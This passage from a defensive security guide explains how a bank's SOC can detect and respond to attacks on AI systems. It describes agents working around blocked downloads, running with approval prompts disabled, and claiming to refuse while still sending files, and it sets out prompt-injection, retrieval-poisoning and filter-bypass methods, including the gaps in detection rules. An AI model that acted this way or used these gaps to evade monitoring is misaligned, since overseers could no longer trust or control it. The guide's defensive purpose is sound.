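    if score is above 0.75:
        ask a language model whether the passage
            instructs an assistant to send data out
        alert if the answer is yes
```

The third rule ignores the wording and looks at what the assistant does.

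```
RULE 3: BEHAVIOUR
within one conversation:
    the agent reads content from outside the bank
    then, within 30 minutes, sends data to destination D
alert if D is not on the approved list
     and no agent at the bank has sent data to D
         in the past 90 days
```

The table shows how the rules should respond to six events.

| Event | Exact text | Similar meaning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
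| The assistant reads a reported page but ignores the hidden text | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| It reads a reported page and sends a file to the reported address | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| It reads a reworded version and sends a file to a different new address | No alert | Probably an alert | Alert |
| It reads the security firm's own article, which quotes the hidden text | Alert | Possibly an alert | No alert |
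| An employee asks it to summarise a web page and email the summary to a new client | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| It reads a reworded version and sends a file through the approved file-sharing service | No alert | Probably an alert | No alert |

The exact-text rule should produce few false alarms, and most of them will probably come from people reading about the attack. It misses any rewording that also uses a new address. The rule that matches similar meanings catches more variants but takes more computation, and it may flag harmless instructions such as "Forward this page to a colleague."

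The behavioural rule would work for an attack nobody has reported yet. It also uses some of the context that, as dogesec points out, a text pattern ignores. But the rule will raise a false alarm whenever an employee has a good reason to contact someone new, and it misses an injection that delays the theft beyond 30 minutes or uses a destination the bank already trusts.

The bank could reduce false alarms by suppressing the alert when the employee typed the destination into the request. But it would then have to keep employees' prompts, at least briefly, so the more precise rule would give employees less privacy.

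The first two rules detect attempted attacks, and the behavioural rule detects activity that may mean an attack succeeded. The bank can therefore give each rule a moderate severity on its own and a high severity when the behavioural rule matches in the same conversation as either of the others. An analyst should phone the employee if suspicious text is followed by data sent to a new address, but can leave the alert until morning if the assistant ignored the text.

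The rules also expire at different rates. The exact-text rule could stop catching new attacks the day the report appears, if the attacker changes the hidden sentence, though it would still help with searching old logs. The rule for similar meaning might last for months, until the bank changes its embedding model and the old threshold no longer applies. The behavioural rule should last as long as attackers need an assistant to send data out, but it will miss data sent through a new tool that nobody has added to the rule.

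### Testing, deployment and review

The SOC should first stage the attack harmlessly. A tester puts a page with hidden instructions on a site the bank owns and has the research assistant read it. The instructions are to send a dummy file to an address the bank also owns. If the model refuses, the exact-text rule and the rule for similar meaning should still raise alerts, but the behavioural rule will have nothing to detect. To test that rule, the tester then needs a script that triggers the tool calls the attack would have caused.

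Next, the SOC runs the rules on the past month's ordinary records. If the behavioural rule produces 60 alerts, the SOC can expect about two a day and decide whether that is worth an analyst's time. The month may contain an unnoticed attack, so someone should look at the alerts before treating them all as false.

Both sets of records are worth keeping, because an analyst who adds an exception to silence a false alarm can easily stop the rule from detecting the real attack. One rule-writing tool listed on Glama, a directory of software for AI agents, proposes exceptions based on false alarms and checks that every known attack still triggers the rule. A SOC can do the same by hand if it has saved the records from its staged attack.

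Running a new rule silently at first is safer because it records matches without alerting anyone or blocking anything. When the rule goes live, each alert should include the page, the file, the destination and a link to the original report. It should also give the analyst a first question to ask, in this case whether the employee told the assistant to send the file.

Each rule's review date should match its expected lifetime. The bank might review the exact-text rule after 30 days and the rule for similar meaning after three months or whenever the embedding model changes. It should review the behavioural rule every time the inventory changes. This upkeep is normal. SigmaHQ's *Release r2026-04-01* (2026), an update to the public Sigma rules, added 57 rules and fixed 23 existing ones. Most of the fixes added exceptions for legitimate software.

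### Rules that others have published

Before writing its own rule, the bank should check whether someone has published a suitable one. Sigma is a good place to start because it is an open format for describing events in any type of log, as SigmaHQ explains. Other programs can convert a Sigma rule into the search language a SOC already uses.

The table shows what a selection of published rules detects and how each relates to real attacks.

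| Rule | What it detects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma, two rules for LiteLLM and TeamPCP | Traces of the malicious LiteLLM packages | The real attack of March 2026 |
| Sigma, agent skill installation | A command that adds a skill to an agent on Windows | A possible route for attackers |
| Elastic, permission bypass | A coding agent that starts with its approval prompts turned off | A risky setting |
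| Elastic, sensitive files | An AI tool opening cloud keys, SSH keys or browser passwords | A possible sign of theft |
| Elastic, persistence | An AI tool making a program start automatically | Matched a suspicious session in July 2026 |
| CraftedSignal, Amazon Bedrock guardrails | Someone deleting a model's safety controls | A possible sign of sabotage |
| CraftedSignal, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Prompts that try to obtain credentials | A possible attack |

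Only the two LiteLLM rules come from a confirmed attack on AI software, and they look for traces of one set of malicious packages. A SOC that installed LiteLLM in March should run them, but they won't help against the next compromised package. The other rules describe sensible things to watch for but come without evidence that they have caught an attacker.

None of these rules would reliably catch the attack on the bank's research assistant. Most examine processes and files on a computer, whereas a hosted assistant runs on a server. The AgentCore rule comes closest, but it examines prompts, and this attack arrives in a web page. According to Elastic's description, its rule for sensitive files receives only file-creation events on Linux, so it can't detect an AI tool reading an existing key there.

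ajking-io's *Cyber Threat Brief* (2026) looked for rules to detect one campaign, in which malicious software packages added a rogue MCP server to the settings of Claude and Cursor. It found only partial matches for Splunk and Microsoft, and no rule for the rogue server in Sigma or Elastic. The nearest Splunk rule came from a different supply-chain attack. The nearest rule in KQL, the search language for Microsoft Defender, detected someone registering an MCP server with Entra, Microsoft's login service. The brief is one person's check from February, so a SOC should search the current libraries before assuming that the gap is still there. CraftedSignal, for example, now has an entry on this method.

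Commercial rule sets are larger. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam doubles AI detection coverage and adds Anthropic Claude support* (2026) reports that the security company Exabeam now has 90 detections for AI. As with feeds, the number doesn't show how many would detect a real attack or how many false alarms they raise.

Sigma rules can carry a label showing how mature they are. "Stable" is meant for rules that have run for a long time in several organisations without obvious false alarms. None of the 294 Sigma rules in a collection on Glama is marked "stable". Security Arsenal publishes a rule for detecting AI agents that open a command line and marks it "experimental". Security Arsenal considers a match more reliable when the agent is working outside office hours. That seems doubtful, because developers often leave coding agents running overnight.

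They also tell users to limit the rule to agents their organisation has approved. RuleHound's *New Agent Skills Installation Attempt Via Node.EXE* gives similar advice for the Sigma rule on skills. Both assume the organisation has an inventory.

### When ordinary coding agents raise alerts

Coding agents already trigger rules that security companies wrote for human attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* counts the Windows computers on which an AI agent's activity matched a rule during seven days in June 2026.

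| Type of activity | Share of blocked activity |
|---|---|
| Access to stored credentials | 56.2% |
| Running code in suspicious ways | 28.8% |
| Programs with a poor or unknown reputation | 4.1% |

Rules that record activity without blocking it had a different pattern. Evading defences made up 38.5% of those matches and communication with outside servers 34%.

The most common credential rule detects programs that decrypt passwords and other data saved in a web browser. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using a popular add-on called GStack to control a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was correct, since password thieves do the same thing.

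An agent's persistence can also make it look like a person. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official website with a Windows utility that attackers also use. Sophos blocked several attempts over ten minutes, and Codex switched to a second such utility, which Sophos also blocked. Analysts used to treat such a switch as a sign of a human attacker.

The percentages cover only activity that came from AI agents, so they don't show what share of all alerts comes from agents. The Hacker News (2026) describes the data as a narrow window on one vendor's customers. Sophos calls the trend clear, although it says the change isn't large yet, but one week of data can't establish a trend. Sophos also couldn't confirm that every case was harmless. In one case, Cursor tried to add a script to the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup, and Sophos couldn't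 determine why.

CraftedSignal turned Sophos's findings into a threat advisory with nine indicators. A SOC should check each indicator before loading it, because the examples include a download from Python's own website.

### Telling an agent's work from an attack

Elastic describes a case from July 2026 that its analysts couldn't settle. On a developer's Mac, commands started by Claude Code logged in to a web application through a temporary public address and downloaded spending figures. They then opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed startup entries to keep it running. Several Elastic rules matched parts of this sequence, but none covered all of it.

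The developer may have wanted to use a private dashboard remotely, but an intruder who wanted lasting access could have left much the same records. Elastic's data contained commands and connections but apparently not the conversation with Claude Code. That conversation might have shown whether the developer requested a tunnel, though asking the developer would probably have been quicker.

Elastic advises analysts to separate the volume of an agent's activity from its outcome. Coding agents start other programs all day, so Elastic's rule for detecting this behavior produces background information rather than urgent alerts. When the same session also involves secrets, tunnels or startup entries, the alert should stay at high severity even if the agent is a trusted product. If the evidence supports both a benign explanation and an intrusion, Elastic recommends recording both rather than treating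 every tunnel as an intrusion.

Sophos makes a similar distinction. It plans to adjust some rules for known, harmless agent behaviour, and has already adjusted one that is more than five years old. Other rules should keep blocking, because actions such as decrypting browser passwords are risky whoever performs them. The agent's settings can help an analyst decide. In both the Sophos and Elastic cases, Claude Code was sometimes running with options that let it skip requests for approval, and Elastic's permission-bypass rule detects such options. They don't prove an attack, but they may mean that nobody checked the command before it ran.

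Exempting everything that Claude Code starts would reduce the alerts, but it would be a serious mistake. If hidden text on a web page takes control of the agent, the malicious commands also come from Claude Code, so the exemption would hide the attack that the bank has just written three rules to catch.

Exceptions should instead name the agent, the action and the data or destination. For example, Claude Code reads its own login token from Keychain, the Mac's password store. Its documentation describes this as expected, so a SOC can exempt Claude Code's access to that one item. Exempting all Keychain use by coding agents would have let through a Cursor session that Elastic blocked, which tried to dump decrypted Keychain data and pick out tokens for other services.

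## Blocking, patching, filtering and response

A detection rule only helps once an attacker has done something. If a SOC learns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in software the company runs, it should fix the software before any rule raises an alert. Whether to act that early depends on the chance of an attack, the harm it would do and the cost of acting on a report that turns out to be wrong:

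act now if: chance of an attack × loss it would cause > cost of acting

Suppose an analyst finds one of the bank's model keys in a public code repository. If there is a 5% chance that someone will misuse it, and misuse would likely cost $20,000, the expected loss is $1,000. Replacing the key takes an engineer about an hour, so the bank should do it without waiting for signs of misuse. The same expected loss wouldn't justify blocking a file-sharing service that 2,000 employees use every day.

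### Matching the control to the intelligence

| Intelligence | First action | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw in software the company runs | Install the patch, or take the server off the internet | Removing an intruder who got in earlier |
| A package or model contains malicious code | Block that version and its hash | Finding copies that someone has already downloaded |
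| Someone has stolen a credential | Revoke it, issue a new one and limit spending | Finding what the thief copied or created |
| A new injection technique makes assistants send out files | Remove a tool permission that the attack needs | Stopping attacks that use the remaining permissions |

Attackers were scanning for vulnerable Langflow servers within a day of the advisory. Many companies can't install a patch that quickly, but they can usually block access to the server from the internet much faster. Blocking access is also the main remedy for Ray, which had no patch.

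The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, recommends responding to a malicious package by finding every version of it across development and production systems. It also recommends checking model files that teams have shared, replacing secrets and temporarily blocking the domains that host the package. Past use matters because blocking new downloads does not remove a copy already in the company's own package store. The company may also need to take an affected model offline, but OWASP advises first checking which business processes depend on its output.

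A stolen model key needs revoking even if the company has already issued a replacement, since the old key may still work. A spending limit reduces the bill from the next theft, though it doesn't prevent a thief from reading stored conversations. If an application normally costs $80 a day, a hard daily limit of $200 would stop a thief from running up a bill of thousands over a weekend. The limit would also stop the company's own application once the thief reached it, so an important service may need an alert at $120 and someone on call.

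With injection techniques, there may be nothing to patch or revoke. The bank's research assistant can read web pages, open confidential files and send email, and an attacker needs all three abilities to steal a file by email. Removing web access would make the assistant nearly useless for research. The bank could instead let the assistant email only the employee using it, or require approval for any new recipient. Approval works less well if employees see 40 requests a day and stop reading them. A stricter option is to stop the assistant from opening confidential folders in any conversation where it has read an outside page.

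### How Cisco turns reports into filter updates

A company can also filter prompts. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and four colleagues (2025), all at Cisco, describe how the company keeps its prompt filters up to date. They argue that no known method stops every new attack on a language model, so a filter's owner should focus on responding quickly rather than finding one best filter.

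Each night, their software collects the previous day's research papers and security posts, removes duplicates and gives each report a priority score:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) ÷ 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of implementation. The result ranges from 0 to 5. If the technique scores 5, the affected models 4 and the ease of implementation 4, a report gets about 3.7 from a source with a credibility of 2 and about 4.7 from a source with a credibility of 5. Low source credibility therefore lowers a serious threat's place in the queue but doesn't remove it.

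Swanda and colleagues describe the technique as the main factor, although the formula gives the source's credibility the same weight. The ease score mixes how easily someone could carry out the attack with whether the attack suits a text-matching rule and whether example data exists. The formula therefore favours threats that Cisco can respond to easily, and a dangerous attack that is hard to write a rule for may have to wait.

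A report above the threshold goes to an analyst. A language model drafts a summary with the technical details and possible defences, and the analyst checks it against the original. Cisco can then use the report in two ways.

The quicker way is a YARA rule that matches text in prompts. An analyst writes the rule by hand, and it needs no retraining. It works best for attacks that reuse a template.

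The slower way is to retrain the machine-learning models in the filter. A program rewrites a collection of harmful requests using the new technique, sometimes as conversations that become harmful only gradually, and labels each example with the technique and the type of harm. Cisco can then train a model to recognise the technique without waiting to collect enough real attacks. A model trained this way should catch more variants than a rule would, though the generated examples may differ from what attackers send.

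The models also need harmless examples with very accurate labels. Suppose Cisco wants a filter to flag no more than one harmless prompt in 1,000. If five in every 1,000 harmless prompts in the training data are wrongly labeled malicious, a model that learned those labels perfectly would flag five times as many as the limit allows. Cisco combines labels from people, several language models, rule matches and the original datasets, and has people review uncertain cases. Its data includes translations, public collections of widely varying quality, and prompts from customers who allow their use.

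### Releasing an update without disrupting customers

A bad filter update can block legitimate requests for every customer at once. Cisco therefore never changes a filter version that customers are using. It installs the new version beside the old one and moves customers to it gradually, so it can move them back if something goes wrong.

| Stage | New text-matching rules | New machine-learning model |
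|---|---|---|
| First check | Scan all stored prompts and compare the matches with those of the old rules | Compare the new and old filters on a selected set of prompts |
| Second check | Run the complete filter on a large set of prompts | Run the new filter in shadow mode |
| Release | Gradual, with shadow mode if needed | Gradual, with the old version still available |

In shadow mode, a new filter runs silently beside the one in use. Cisco's staff check how many harmless prompts it flags, how many attacks it catches and how much its total flags differ from the old version's. This takes days or weeks for a model. Rules take less time because their effects are easier to predict, and they can provide protection while a model is in training.

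Swanda and colleagues claim that use by large companies has "validated the platform's effectiveness", but they publish no supporting figures, such as how many attacks the filters catch, how many harmless prompts they block or how long it takes to turn a report into a rule. They also describe no outside evaluation. The release process is still worth copying, because keeping the old version ready makes sense whether or not Cisco's claim is true. A company considering buying the filters should ask for the missing figures.

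### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter may do well against a fixed list of prompts but badly against an attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the result of the last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Swanda and colleagues also cite tests, published by Hackett and colleagues in 2025, in which many prominent filters failed, with attack success rates of up to 100%. That figure is the worst case, and newer filters may do better. But Cisco's staff, who have an incentive to promote filters, write that they know of no filter that is impossible to bypass.

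Even a good filter has trouble with repeated attempts. If it stops 99% of them and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts. The company could suspend an account after ten blocked prompts, but that wouldn't help against someone who buys the same product, practises on it privately and then plants only the successful prompt in a web page.

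A filter that learns from known prompts therefore needs permission limits behind it. If the research assistant can't email outsiders, an injection that gets past the filter can't make it send them a file. Swanda and colleagues mention a more ambitious design, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which borrows from conventional software security the principle that untrusted input shouldn't be able to change a program's sequence of steps.

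Filters are still useful because they stop people who copy prompts from the internet, and a blocked attempt may give the SOC an early warning. They are also useful because permission limits do little about an injection that only makes the assistant give a false answer.

### Turning a report into a repeatable test

When someone reports a new technique, the bank can reuse the harmless attack it staged for its detection rules, this time to test the assistant itself. The hidden instructions should follow the method in the report, and the dummy file should contain a unique string. The assistant fails the test if that string reaches the bank's test address.

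The tester should judge the result from the tool calls and the test address's log, because an assistant may write that it has refused and still send the file, or write that it has sent a file that never left. The record should include the versions of the model and filter, the operator's instructions and the assistant's permissions. The bank can then repeat the test whenever one of them changes to check whether a fixed problem has come back, which is called regression testing. OWASP recommends retesting a repaired model with known prompts and new attacks.

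One run isn't enough, since a model may respond differently each time. If the attack fails in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take roughly 300 failures in a row.

Those figures apply only to the exact page in the test. They are almost no use for predicting results on a reworded page, an instruction in another language or the same instruction in an email. The bank can test variants, but it should keep some of them from the people who adjust the filter. Otherwise, they may tune the filter to those variants without making it better at catching others. Cisco's program for generating attacks has the same limitation if the company uses similar examples for training and testing.

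Testing permissions covers more variants. The script that triggered tool calls for the behavioural rule can request the forbidden email directly, as though an injection had already succeeded. If the email system blocks the request, it should do so regardless of the injection's wording. The test doesn't cover other routes, such as the file-sharing service, so each tool needs its own test.

### Two guides and one poisoned document

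Suppose a thief uses a bank employee's account to add a fake supplier list to the bank's document store. The list gives the thief's account number for a real supplier. The bank's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches the store and gives the model relevant passages along with the employee's question. Employees who ask where to pay that supplier now get the thief's account number, although the model itself has not changed.

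Besides OWASP's guide, the bank could consult the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project hosted by OASIS Open. The table compares what the two guides offer for this scenario.

| Task | CoSAI | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Copy the evidence before containment, including the state of the document index | Keep logs, configurations and datasets in storage that nobody can alter |
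| Isolate | Remove the suspicious item from the index | Quarantine suspicious sessions and restrict access to models and data |
| Roll back | Correct or remove the item, then rebuild the index | Restore trusted model files and clean the training data |
| Report | Consult lawyers about the laws that apply, remove personal data and share the technique | Share findings without identifying details, for example with MITRE or an ISAC |

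CoSAI's guide is better for this incident. OWASP explains clearly how an attacker can poison a document store, but its lists of containment, eradication and recovery steps for attacks on AI systems have no step for the store. If the bank followed them literally, it could replace or retrain a good model and leave the fake list in place. OWASP's advice to log which passages the assistant retrieves is more useful, because the bank needs those records to find out who saw the wrong number.

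CoSAI's playbook for poisoned retrieval sets out five response steps in order: remove the item, alert the responsible team, have a person review it, rebuild the index and log the incident. It has no step for copying evidence, even though the guide elsewhere requires a copy before containment. Before removing the item, the bank should save the document, its index entries and the record of who uploaded it, which shouldn't take long. If copying the full index would delay removal, that can be done afterwards.

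The playbook also omits the most urgent task here, which is finding everyone who received the false number and stopping their payments. The main guide does cover identifying affected users, so the bank needs to read both. If the assistant remembers past conversations, someone must also find the number in its memory and remove it, which another CoSAI playbook covers.

The playbooks in CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* need work before use, although the guide calls them "immediately usable". They use CACAO, a standard format that lets software carry out response steps. But the playbook for poisoned retrieval contains descriptions instead of commands, and it uses a step type, "decision", that is missing from the guide's list of CACAO step types. Software that enforces the standard would probably reject it. The technique numbers also need checking, because the guide labels data poisoning AT1050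 and attributes that number to ATLAS, whose technique numbers begin with AML.T.

Before reporting the incident, the bank needs to know whether it was an attack. An employee could have uploaded an old supplier list by mistake, with similar results. OWASP would call both an AI incident, because its definition includes harmful errors that involve no attacker. NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a set of slides, separates attacks on AI systems from misuse and malfunction. The distinction matters little in the first hour, because the bank has to remove the list either way. Afterwards, if it was an attack, the bank has to search for the stolen account's other activity and may have to notify a regulator. CoSAI names several laws that might apply, including the EU's data protection and financial resilience rules, and leaves the decision to lawyers.

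### What to automate when the source is weak

A SOC can't investigate every entry in a feed before responding, but it can choose automatic responses according to how much harm a mistake would do. The responses in the table are for reports that come from an unknown source or that nobody has confirmed.

| Action | Automate it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search old logs | Yes | It changes nothing |
| Run a new rule silently | Yes | It blocks nobody |
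| Hold a new package or document for review | Usually | Someone can release it later the same day |
| Block an address for 24 hours | Only if nobody at the company has used it recently | It may belong to a legitimate service |
| Revoke a working key | Only if a replacement is ready | The application may stop |
| Suspend an employee, delete a document or shut down an assistant | No | A mistake interrupts work or destroys evidence |

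Automatic blocks should expire unless an analyst renews them. The SOC can also adopt Cisco's practice of comparing results before a release. If a new indicator would have blocked 300 employees yesterday, the software should require an analyst's approval before applying it. A cap on automatic blocks per hour would limit the damage from a faulty feed.

Attackers can exploit automatic responses too. If the bank's software removes any document that contains suspicious instructions, someone with permission to comment on the fraud team's manual could add such instructions in a comment, and the assistant could no longer use the manual in its answers. Removing only the comment would be safer. For documents that many people depend on, the software could restore the last approved version and ask the owner to check the change.

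Someone also has to be able to undo an automatic block when the blocking software itself is at fault. Swanda and colleagues cite a 2012 case in which Sophos' antivirus software misidentified its own updater as malware and quarantined it, so customers' computers couldn't download new signatures. A SOC should therefore keep a way to reverse blocks that doesn't depend on the system that applied them, and practise using it.
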